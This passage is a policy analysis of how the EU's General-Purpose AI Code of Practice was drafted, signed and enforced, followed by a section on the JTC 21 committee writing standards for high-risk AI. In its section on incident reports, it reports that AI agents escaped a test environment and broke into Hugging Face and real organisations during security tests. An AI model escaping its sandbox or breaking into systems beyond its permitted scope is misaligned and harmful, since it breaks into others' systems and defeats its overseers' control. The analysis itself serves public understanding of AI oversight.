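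Under the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and appropriate third parties. The draft did not specify how much testing was sufficient or who was an appropriate tester, and the chairs listed both as open questions.

According to the chairs' notes in the second draft, providers replied that there were still few qualified evaluators, that outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could become an approval system in practice. Other participants wanted outside testing to be mandatory. Everyone asked for more detail on who would qualify as an evaluator.

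The second draft supplied that detail and gave the providers much of what they wanted. For each systemic risk, a provider needed no outside assessor if it could show that its new model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, and if it had enough expertise to assess the risk itself. Otherwise it had to look for an assessor with knowledge of the risk, technical skill, good information security and enough independence. If an honest search failed, the provider could rely on its own assessment and explain why. It could also disagree with the assessors if it recorded the disagreement.

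This version was far more precise than the first and easier to comply with, a combination that is possible under the model of a signing firm. An outsider could now follow the reasoning step by step, but the company was the first to judge whether the rule applied to it.

The concession didn't last. The Ada Lovelace Institute said the third draft made it harder for providers to exclude themselves from outside assessment. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), civil society organisations still objected that the duty covered only risks the provider had itself identified.

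The final text requires outside evaluation by default. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company is exempt only if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. Campos illustrates similar safety with a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. Once the company has shown that the large model is safe, it has little extra to do for the other two if it protects them in the same way.

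In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, an analysis for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) expect this exemption to matter little at the frontier, because companies want each new release to differ from the last. The exemption for companies that cannot find an evaluator may matter more, because it is widest when qualified evaluators are scarce, as the providers had said they were.

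The definitions in the list of risks became more exact early in the drafting. In November, "cyber offence" included any risk from capabilities such as finding vulnerabilities, which is also routine work for people who defend computer systems. In December, it meant capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The first definition of manipulation included the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which no company could have measured, and the chairs dropped that phrase.

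Both of these drafts included discrimination on the main list. The chairs moved it in March 2025 to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". Torchio and Goodger date its demotion to the second draft, but that draft still lists "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that signatories must treat as systemic.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) responded within a week, arguing that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and that Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives discrimination as an example. The joint letter added that the draft departed from the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which Bengio had chaired and which treats such harms as risks of general-purpose models.

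It is less clear who asked for the change. According to Torchio and Goodger, industry opposed strict rules on risk in general, but there was also a legal argument for the change. Under the Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a new one. Both sides could cite the Act, so the drafters had to choose between them.

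Discrimination didn't return to the main list. According to Campos, the final text requires companies to manage four risks by default: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Torchio and Goodger welcome the final version for no longer separating risks into tiers. That seems too generous, since companies must address those four in every case but only have to examine whether others are systemic. This duty is still firmer than the "potential consideration" in the March draft, because companies must analyse risks such as major accidents, child sexual abuse material and harm to mental health, and document their conclusions.

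Tallberg's theory predicts that appointed experts will steer a text towards their own views. The surviving list of dangers fits this, since Bengio had warned publicly about loss of control for years. But it also fits the view that companies got the list they wanted, because several of them already tested for most of these dangers and few had a programme on large-scale discrimination. It isn't possible to tell from the drafts which explanation is correct.

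### Precise dates and flexible goals

The chairs had promised from the start to be specific. In the first draft they described a hierarchy from broad measures down to key performance indicators, and in the second they gave examples. Companies would have procedures for 100 per cent of the relevant commitments. They would give independent researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request, and let them publish their findings after a 60-day notice period.

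The chairs removed all key performance indicators (KPIs) from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), told participants not to expect any in the final code, and said that they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. The final text has no KPIs. According to MediaLaws, the Commission accepted this for the time being because the code was new and the signatories differed in capacity, but encouraged them to develop KPIs later. Some of the dropped indicators were of little use, because a company could have scored 100 per cent by writing a poor procedure for every commitment. The time limits for researchers were more useful, because a researcher could have shown that a company had missed one.

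The final text requires each company to write a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The company must confirm this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. In the framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached.

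The text is much less specific about how safe a model has to be. A framework must be "state-of-the-art", and the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them. Campos defends this approach because it gives companies goals and lets them find better ways to reach them. He argues that each detailed measure serves a broader commitment, so a company can't easily satisfy the wording of one measure while defeating its purpose. He also expects the AI Office to update its view of the state of the art as the field advances.

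On the scale from the opening section, the code is moderately precise and delegates a good deal. It resembles the early European competition rules, where an authority's decisions added detail to a broad standard. The code's strictness therefore depends heavily on the AI Office, and this worried the safety chairs. They wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and observed that its people were good but few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of tracking frontier AI.

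### How much of this companies already did

Compliance with the code means less if companies were already doing what it requires before they signed. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the third draft largely drew on companies' existing practices and on voluntary international commitments they should already have been keeping. She thought it would be useful as a compliance tool but would not, for now, do much to raise standards.

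The code could still require changes from every company, even if each of its measures had a precedent somewhere in the industry. Suppose there are ten measures and five companies, and each company follows six of the measures, so that three companies follow each one. Every measure then has a precedent, but every company has to adopt four new practices to follow all ten. Campos describes roughly this pattern. Each company picked its own items, with one testing for persuasion and another for cyber risks, and none was better than the rest on everything.

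Campos thinks the final text goes further than existing practice in several places. Companies had rarely described the scenarios that worried them, such as how a particular kind of attacker might use a model to build a weapon, and without these nobody could judge whether their safety thresholds made sense. The code requires them to model such scenarios and estimate the level of risk, at least as a range. They also have to complete their evaluations before release. He points out that Google released Gemini 2.5 well before publishing the report on its safety tests, which left outsiders unsure whether the tests had come first.

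His most telling example is the code's requirement that companies protect their models from theft by anyone short of a state, including their own employees. According to Campos, Anthropic had a similar standard but removed insider threats from it ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. The company said it had reassessed the risk. Campos suspects that it had also found the standard too hard to meet in time. Because a company can't change a shared code alone, as it can its own policy, even a code that only copied existing practice could later make it harder for companies to weaken their commitments.

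Campos was predicting how the code would work, and he may be inclined to favor it because he advises governments and companies on this kind of risk management. Still, his examples are specific enough to check. Based on evidence from 2025, the code seems to have called for moderate changes at each company, mostly by requiring all of them to do what only some had done.

### Did providers have privileged access?

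Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, reported in April 2025 that industry had privileged access to the Commission and the chairs. MediaLaws makes the same complaint. Providers could speak to the chairs in dedicated workshops (Campos counts more than ten), while a civil society group could only try to get one of the ten speaking slots or fill in a form. The tight schedule added to the imbalance because small charities, unlike large companies, usually can't assign several people to read a long draft in two weeks.

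The Commission replied that the code was addressed mainly to providers. It also said that it was keeping the discussions transparent, and in its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) it promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants. Its notice for the next draft, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), said that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for firms that build on the models. MediaLaws maintains, however, that participants never received an invitation to such a workshop.

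The wording of the law supports the Commission here. MediaLaws quotes Article 56 as calling for the "involvement of all interested parties", but the full text, which MediaLaws also reprints, says that a code should take due account of their needs and interests. Under the Article, the AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society and academics "may support the process". Unequal access was therefore partly the legislators' choice. There was also a practical case for it, since the chairs could hardly find out what companies would accept without talking to them.

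It is harder to establish whether access gave the companies influence. The second draft contains fairly clear examples of it. The chairs narrowed the rules on outside evaluation and dropped a rule that the safety report sent to the AI Office had to be the one the company used for its own decisions. Some respondents had warned that, under that rule, lawyers would insist on approving research into risks before staff could begin it. But the rules on outside evaluation became stricter again between December and July, although the companies had their workshops throughout. If providers had controlled the text, they would presumably have kept that concession.

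The period after the third draft is more troubling. Comments on it closed on 30 March, and the final text appeared more than three months later. Providers were consulted in between, but no further draft was made public. Experts from the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission became much less transparent around then. They say whistleblower protections were among the provisions dropped from the final text.

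Lobbying may have contributed to this loss, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. In their closing statement, the safety chairs called existing legal protections for whistleblowers limited and urged the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel. They would have had little reason to raise the subject if they had willingly traded the protections away. More likely, they ran into one of the legal constraints they mentioned, or the Commission overruled them. Without a published draft or an explanation of the changes, outsiders can't tell.

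### Did the drafters exceed the Act?

Companies and some legal experts had the opposite complaint, that the code demanded more than the legislators had enacted. US companies repeatedly said they might not sign, and the Trump administration also pressed the Commission. Outside evaluation was the obvious target, because Article 55 of the Act requires a provider to evaluate its model but doesn't require anyone else to do so. When the first draft came out, The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the Act did not provide for external audits.

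The chairs answered that their rule followed from Recital 114, which mentions independent external testing as one way, where appropriate, of carrying out the evaluation. This reading is reasonable but not decisive, because the recital refers to internal or external testing, and recitals help to interpret a law without adding duties to it. A company could fairly say that the legislators had left the choice to providers and that the chairs had taken it away. The chairs could fairly reply that "where appropriate" has to mean something, and that working out the procedures for assessing risk was their task under Article 56.

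The chairs' case is stronger for the code as a whole than for this one rule. Much of what critics called overreach was detail that Article 56 required, and where the chairs thought the Act set a limit, they seem to have respected it, even when that meant giving up provisions they favoured. But civil society groups accused them of doing less than the Act required on fundamental rights. Complaints from both sides suggest that the Act was too vague on these points for any draft to satisfy everyone, though they don't prove that the code is balanced.

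The other defence was that the code is optional. A company that considered outside evaluation excessive could decline to sign and show in some other way that it met Article 55. The value of that option depended on how the AI Office would treat companies that did not sign.

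## How the EU Code gained legal weight, and its enforcement so far

A company must meet its duties under the AI Act, including any under Articles 53 and 55, whether or not it signs the code. The law firm Paul, Weiss explained when the final text came out that the code creates no binding obligations and only offers guidance on existing ones. Signing is a way for a company to prove that it complies with the Act. But the AI Office judges that proof, and it assesses even companies that reject the code against it, so the code has more legal weight than its voluntary status implies.

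### Three ways to prove compliance

The code had no official standing when it came out on 10 July 2025. On 1 August, the day before the duties began, the Commission published an opinion that the code was adequate under Article 56. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Commission left a separate assessment to the AI Board, where the member states sit, and noted that the code might need adapting later. The Board also found the code adequate. Signatories could then rely on the code, whose wording had not changed since July, as evidence that they met Articles 53 and 55.

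The code protects a company less than a harmonised standard would, because only the standard would bring a presumption of conformity. No such standard existed for general-purpose models when the code came out, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a bridge until one exists.

| Route | What the company has to show | How the AI Office starts |
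|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | That it follows the standard | It presumes compliance with the duties covered |
| Code of practice | That it keeps the code's commitments | It concentrates on checking those commitments |
| Other means | What it does, and why that satisfies the Act | It has to assess the company's own method |

The lack of a presumption of conformity could matter in a dispute over discrimination, which the chairs removed from the main list of risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission still counts threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. Suppose a signatory examined discrimination as the code requires, concluded that it was not a systemic risk and did nothing more. The AI Office could accept that the company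 had followed the code and still ask whether it had met Article 55. If the company had followed a harmonised standard covering the same obligations, the office would first have to rebut the presumption.

### What a signature buys

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the AI Office concentrates on whether signatories keep their commitments. A company that doesn't sign must report its measures and explain why they satisfy the Act, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the office knows less about how the company works.

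The gap analysis extends the code's influence to companies that rejected it. Such a company can use a different method, but the obvious way to show that the method is good enough is to compare it with the code's measures. The Commission gives the gap analysis only as an example, but a company that left it out could expect the AI Office to make the comparison itself.

In the model of a signing firm, the extra requests correspond to the closer inspection that made refusal less attractive. The Commission also made signing less burdensome. It accepted that companies might need time to put some measures in place, such as those on cybersecurity, and promised to treat signatories that had not yet done everything as acting in good faith. Signatories may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, but it can only invite signatories to sign the new version, so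 some companies that signed the first version could decline a stricter second one.

A company can be fined only for breaching the Act, not for breaking the code itself. A signatory that missed a commitment could argue that it had met Article 55 some other way, though this would be awkward if it had told the regulator it would comply by following the code.

The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. Abbott and colleagues warned that companies end up interpreting vague norms for themselves when no authority does it for them. Companies help interpret the code through the taskforce, but the AI Office is also the regulator and can later act on its own interpretation.

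### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove by other means that it complies with the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta had not signed any part of the code, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, were not on the list either.

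In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By September, eight small firms, none of them a leading developer, had left and one had joined. The Commission's powers to impose fines began between those dates, which might have made some firms reconsider. It is just as possible that they had realised they didn't provide general-purpose models and so didn't need the code.

Meta announced in July 2025, eight days after the final text came out, that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Later that month, xAI said it supported AI safety and would sign the code's safety chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. Google signed the code despite similar worries. Its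 president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and requirements that exposed trade secrets could hold back European AI.

xAI's choice could fit the idea that precise wording deters companies from signing, even though the company accepted the safety chapter, which is by far the longest and most detailed of the code's three. Despite its detail, that chapter leaves the most room for judgement, because each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The transparency chapter, which xAI refused, comes with a form that lists exactly what to document.

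The reasons xAI gave favour a simpler explanation, the cost of complying, *c* in the model, rather than the chance that someone can prove a breach, *p*. It complained about what the copyright rules demanded, and those rules affect the supply of training data that every developer needs. Meta's complaint about scope is also about cost. Its other complaint, legal uncertainty, would even suggest that a more precise text might have been easier to sign. These stated reasons are weak evidence, because a company that has decided to refuse will naturally choose reasons that sound respectable. Meta had also built its AI strategy around models that anyone could download. A company has much less control over such models after release, so complying with parts of the safety chapter was probably costlier for Meta than for its rivals.

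The signatures show that most of the leading Western developers were willing to sign a moderately precise text, even with penalties behind the duties it covers. The model predicts this outcome when refusing also has serious disadvantages. But signing required so little and was so easy to reverse that the result is weak evidence of whether the same companies would sign a text with firm limits on risk.

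### A year of duties without penalties

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision during that year as very cooperative. The AI Office held informal talks with companies about compliance and depended on their goodwill for access to their models.

The Commission's dependence on AI companies for access to their models became clear in the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with advanced hacking skills, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access. Both companies had signed the code. The AI Security Institute in Britain, which is outside the EU, had already tested Mythos directly. Thomas Regnier,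 a Commission spokesman, avoided saying whether the Commission had asked Anthropic for access.

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with many European customers, that could cost more than the fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber big fines in the first year.

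The office also gained 38 staff, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report. These recruits have to monitor the whole industry, while the code's safety chairs had wanted 100 staff in the AI safety unit alone.

The chairs' request for a dedicated whistleblowing channel fared better. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a tool that lets employees and contractors of model providers report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Firms that build products on someone else's model can lodge formal complaints about the provider. The public also has a complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. A campaign group therefore can't use it to report a company it thinks has broken its safety promises, and has to persuade the AI Office by other means.

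### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, issuing its first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, which is probably when the office sent them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote about them on LinkedIn.

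The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests for information, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, and about 20 had to answer questions about copyright and training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, so the AI Office's scrutiny extended to companies that had not signed the Code.

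It is not clear that the requests were legally binding, though news reports often described them that way. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but risks a fine if it gives a wrong or misleading answer. But Mondaq treats requests to model providers, which come under Article 91 of the Act, as legally binding. Virkkunen said in November that every company had replied to the safety questions, so the distinction had no practical effect on them.

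The training-data requests come closest to testing what happens when a law becomes enforceable but its wording stays the same. Mondaq reports that they went to companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks on compliance. These companies could hardly blame vague drafting, since the AI Office had written a template for the summary. Some may have been relying on the extra time the law allows for older models. Others seem to have ignored a fairly precise legal duty for a year while nobody could fine them. If they now publish their summaries, the threat of a penalty will have led to compliance that the template alone did not.

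The AI Office's safety questions covered outside testing, the subject of the most contested rule in the code. The office asked companies how they used outside experts to test their models, and sent guidance on how such an evaluation should work. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen explaining to Portuguese journalists that outside testing of very capable models was an obligation under the Act.

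The Act isn't that clear, as the chairs' critics had pointed out, and it is the code that makes outside evaluation the default. Virkkunen's remark to journalists was not a legal position, and she may have conflated the Act and the code. But if the AI Office held a company that had not signed the code to the same rule, a provision that nine experts drafted would in effect bind companies that had refused it. A court might then have to decide whether the code went beyond the Act, as Meta claimed.

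The drafters also still have influence through the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, which includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the code's chairs. His presence should help the office apply the text as the drafters intended, but it also gives a company that thinks they overreached some reason to doubt that it will get a fresh hearing.

### Incident reports and escaped agents

Three weeks before the new powers began, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during security tests, after a configuration error left the tests connected to the internet. The Act and the code both require companies to report serious incidents, so these cases were an early chance to see whether signatories did.

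They did, at least in part. A Commission official quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. But the Commission did not know how many there had been. In November, Virkkunen said the Commission had received reports but not complete information, and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She also said companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

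Her last point matters for judging compliance, because hiding an incident breaks a reporting rule, but failing to notice one is a monitoring problem that no reporting deadline will fix. The Commission has not said whether companies hid or missed the cases it found in the newspapers, or whether all of those cases were serious enough for the reporting duty to apply.

On 11 September Regnier told reporters that providers should "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission then sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, on 6 November according to Virkkunen but in October according to Bloomberg. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had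 occurred, which had taken place in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had since changed. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Such requests are the step before an investigation, though some earlier news reports had called them one. As of 4 December, the Commission had not penalised either company.

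### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Any formal case will have to address the fact that these incidents happened during tests. The Act contains exemptions for research and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers argue that it doesn't apply. But a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission would not apply the rules to testing as such, but would apply them once a model got out and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

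The wording partly supports each side. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Under the official's reading, however, two companies could run the same careless test, and the Act would apply only to the one whose agents happened to escape. Bloomberg's sources suggest a third approach, in which the breach would be a failure to assess the risks of internal research. This fits Article 55 better, but the Commission would have to examine the testing phase, which the official said it would leave alone.

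The code can't settle the question, because a voluntary text cannot extend the law. It could still affect the outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed a chapter that commits them to managing risks before release. Because they chose the code as their way to prove compliance, the Commission can check whether they followed it. Meta, which did not sign, would be judged only on what the Act itself requires.

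It is unclear whether the Commission is willing to bring a case. In the model, the threat of a fine works only if companies expect the regulator to carry it out. President Trump has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which Campos founded, said in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission had asked many questions but announced no decision on whether any company's safety measures met Article 55.

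Until it makes one, nobody can say how much a signature protects a company after a serious failure, or how good the alternative has to be for a company that refuses to sign. The rules also do not yet apply to every model. When the European Commission published the code, it said that enforcement would start after one year for new models and after two for existing ones, so companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

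## The European committee writing standards for high-risk AI

No harmonised standard existed for general-purpose models, so the code of practice filled the gap. For high-risk AI systems, the EU planned to rely on harmonised standards from the start. These systems help make decisions in sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and border control, or serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. In the AI Act, legislators set broad requirements for high-risk systems and left most of the technical detail to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC run together.

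A law was already expected when JTC 21 began work, and the committee had a formal order from the Commission and more experts than any other CEN-CENELEC committee. But the Commission did not recognise the first of its harmonised standards until October 2026, after the EU had postponed the duties that the standard supports.

### What the Commission ordered

CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The committee's official scope, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, is to produce standards on AI "and related use of data", guide other technical committees and consider adopting international standards. This scope is too broad to define when the committee's work is complete.

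The Commission narrowed the task in May 2023 with a standardisation request, a formal order that CEN and CENELEC could accept or refuse. They accepted, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. The request covers ten subjects, according to the policy magazine The European Files. Five are qualities of the AI system: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, transparency and human oversight. The other five are procedures for managing risks, handling data, keeping records, controlling quality and checking that a system complies, which the EU calls conformity assessment.

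The request fixed the subjects and the date but not the number of documents, and the programme grew. *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge's study of how the EU influences standards bodies, counted 40 JTC 21 projects in November 2025, including 31 harmonised standards. The request also left open some of the most political questions. Hennessy and Mügge give the example of how much bias may remain in an algorithm after its developers have tried to remove it. Engineers can measure bias in several ways, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it a job applicant should have to tolerate.

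The drafters also started before the law was final. The 2023 request covered the Act as the European Commission had proposed it, and legislators then spent another year changing it. In 2025, when the work was well under way, the Commission replaced the request to match the adopted law.

### From working draft to the Official Journal

A text has to get past several groups before it has any legal effect.

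| Stage | Who decides | What can stop the text |
|---|---|---|
| Working draft | Experts in a working group | Sustained objections |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | A negative vote |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | A negative vote on the final text |
| Assessment | The Commission | A finding that the text falls short of the Act or the request |
| After citation in the Official Journal | The Commission, if Parliament or a member state objects | Restriction or withdrawal of the citation |

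A working group of experts writes the draft and tries to reach consensus on it. This can be slow even when nobody blocks the text outright. In late 2025 the group on risk management was still going through its draft clause by clause to deal with requests to reconsider points it had already decided.

In the public enquiry, the national standards bodies consult people in their own countries, send comments and vote. The enquiry on one JTC 21 standard, about the skills of professional AI ethicists, lasted 12 weeks. The working group then normally deals with the comments and sends a final text to the national bodies for a formal vote. A draft intended for legal recognition also needs an Annex ZA, a table showing which clauses support which parts of the law.

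A European standard that has passed all these votes is still voluntary. It gives a presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission used to depend on outside consultants to assess standards, and problems often emerged so late that it had to reject a text or send it back. For AI, the Commission decided to use its own staff, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials practised by reviewing all of JTC 21's drafts.

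The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it may check whether a standard meets the law but may not otherwise interfere in its substance. In its 2016 James Elliott Construction ruling, the EU's Court of Justice required the Commission to monitor the drafting in detail and confirm that the final text complied with the law.

### Who takes part and who decides

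JTC 21 has over 1,000 experts in five working groups. They come from industry, including large American technology companies, and from universities and civil society. Some European associations representing consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses have a right to join JTC 21 but not international committees, some of which have turned them away.

Only national standards bodies can take the formal decisions. The EU introduced this rule in 2022 for all standards that the Commission requests, after complaining that some multinationals had gained more votes than the bodies representing everyone else. That complaint was mainly about ETSI, the third European standards body. Companies can still influence the standards, because their employees can write drafts and help to form national positions. A company with offices in ten countries can join the discussion in all ten,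 while a small charity can rarely manage more than one.

The committee's chair runs the plenary meetings, a convenor leads each working group, and a project leader looks after each draft. They can set the agenda, propose wording and judge consensus, but unlike the chairs of the EU's general-purpose AI code, they can't impose a text. They can't change the procedure either, because that power belongs to the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees.

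Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The claim is hard to check from official records because the working documents are confidential. When the complainant asked which organisations the experts worked for, the Commission said it had no documents showing this. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

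The secrecy also limits research. Hennessy and Mügge studied more than 50 documents and interviewed ten people off the record between October 2024 and March 2025. They mostly interviewed whoever was willing to talk, so the sample can't show what a typical member thinks. Two people involved in JTC 21 told them that Commission officials had commented on drafts that conflicted with the Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this claim cautiously because they had so few sources.

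The Commission's own account makes it plausible. Seven of its officials had registered as observers by February 2026. They had no votes and, according to the Commission, did not draft anything, but they explained the law and pointed out problems. They hardly need votes to influence the standard, because the experts know the Commission will later decide whether to cite it. One policymaker told Hennessy and Mügge that the Commission wins arguments in these meetings through knowledge, and that political pressure doesn't work. The Commission's power over citation can still matter, because knowing what it will accept is very useful in those arguments.

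### Why the standards were late

Much of the committee's lateness comes from its deadline. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects in about a third of the usual time, in a field with few earlier standards to copy. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* gives six years as the average time for developing a European standard. Unless that average counts the time very differently, JTC 21's first harmonised standard was quick by that measure, taking about three years and five months from the Commission's request to its citation.

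The breadth of the task made the deadline harder to meet. JTC 21 was also working on documents that nobody had requested, such as the standard for AI ethicists. On 30 September 2025 the technical boards stopped registering new projects unrelated to the request until the public enquiries on the requested standards were over, which suggests they saw the extra projects as a burden on the committee. The requested documents were also still changing. That autumn, several months after the original deadline, the committee approved new scopes for both parts of its standard on trustworthiness. One part covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other covered accuracy and robustness.

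The committee had over 1,000 experts, so a shortage of them is a less obvious explanation. But many were new to writing standards, and each additional member could submit more comments that somebody had to answer. When the technical boards later wanted drafts finished quickly, they asked for small groups of experts who were already active. This suggests that a fairly small core could do the skilled drafting, and that adding members would not have solved the problem.

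Disagreement about fundamental rights probably mattered more. Product standards usually deal with dangers such as fire or electric shock, on which engineers can agree fairly easily. The AI Act also requires protection against harms such as discrimination. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts about fairness in large language models. The interviewees thought international standards bodies had strong reputations and sound procedures but struggled to handle questions of value, secure broad participation and keep up with technical change. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that these bodies should concentrate on well-established problems and leave the newest ones to faster institutions. Ziosi was a vice-chair of one such alternative, the EU's general-purpose code, but their sample deliberately included people from inside and outside the traditional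 bodies.

JTC 21's own record allows a rough comparison. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which a JTC 21 task group reviews, reports that on 14 October 2025 one working group agreed unanimously on the draft standard for quality management, while another hoped to have working drafts on bias and dataset quality by December. The committee, the law and the original deadline were the same, so none of these can explain the difference. The subject could explain it, because a quality management standard mostly sets out the procedures a company should have and doesn't need to define how much bias is too much. But companies have also been writing quality manuals for decades, so the drafters had better models to work from. The comparison therefore can't show whether the work on bias and datasets was slower because of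 disagreement over values or lack of experience.

About 20 of the 82 AI projects at ISO and IEC overlap with JTC 21's programme, and the committee can adopt their standards with or without changes. Reuse seems to have saved less work than one might expect. Each text still has to fit the European law, and for quality management JTC 21 wrote a new standard even though ISO/IEC 42001 already covered the management of AI. The committee also doesn't control the international timetable. ISO registered the draft standard on logging on 17 September 2025, but because of translation its three-month ballot could not open until 18 November. That two-month wait explains little of a delay that exceeded a year.

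The deadline and the breadth of the task are the best-supported causes of the delay. The late changes to the Act and to the request must have made both problems worse. Disputes about rights probably explain why some standards fell further behind than others.

Research on groups suggests another possibility, that members put their employers' goals ahead of the committee's. Some companies might have preferred no standard to a demanding one. There is no public evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, but outsiders can't read the minutes, so this is only weak evidence that no one did. The unanimous agreement on quality management suggests that obstruction was not widespread.

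### The emergency measures of October 2025

On 14–16 October 2025 the technical boards changed how JTC 21 worked. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they aimed to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

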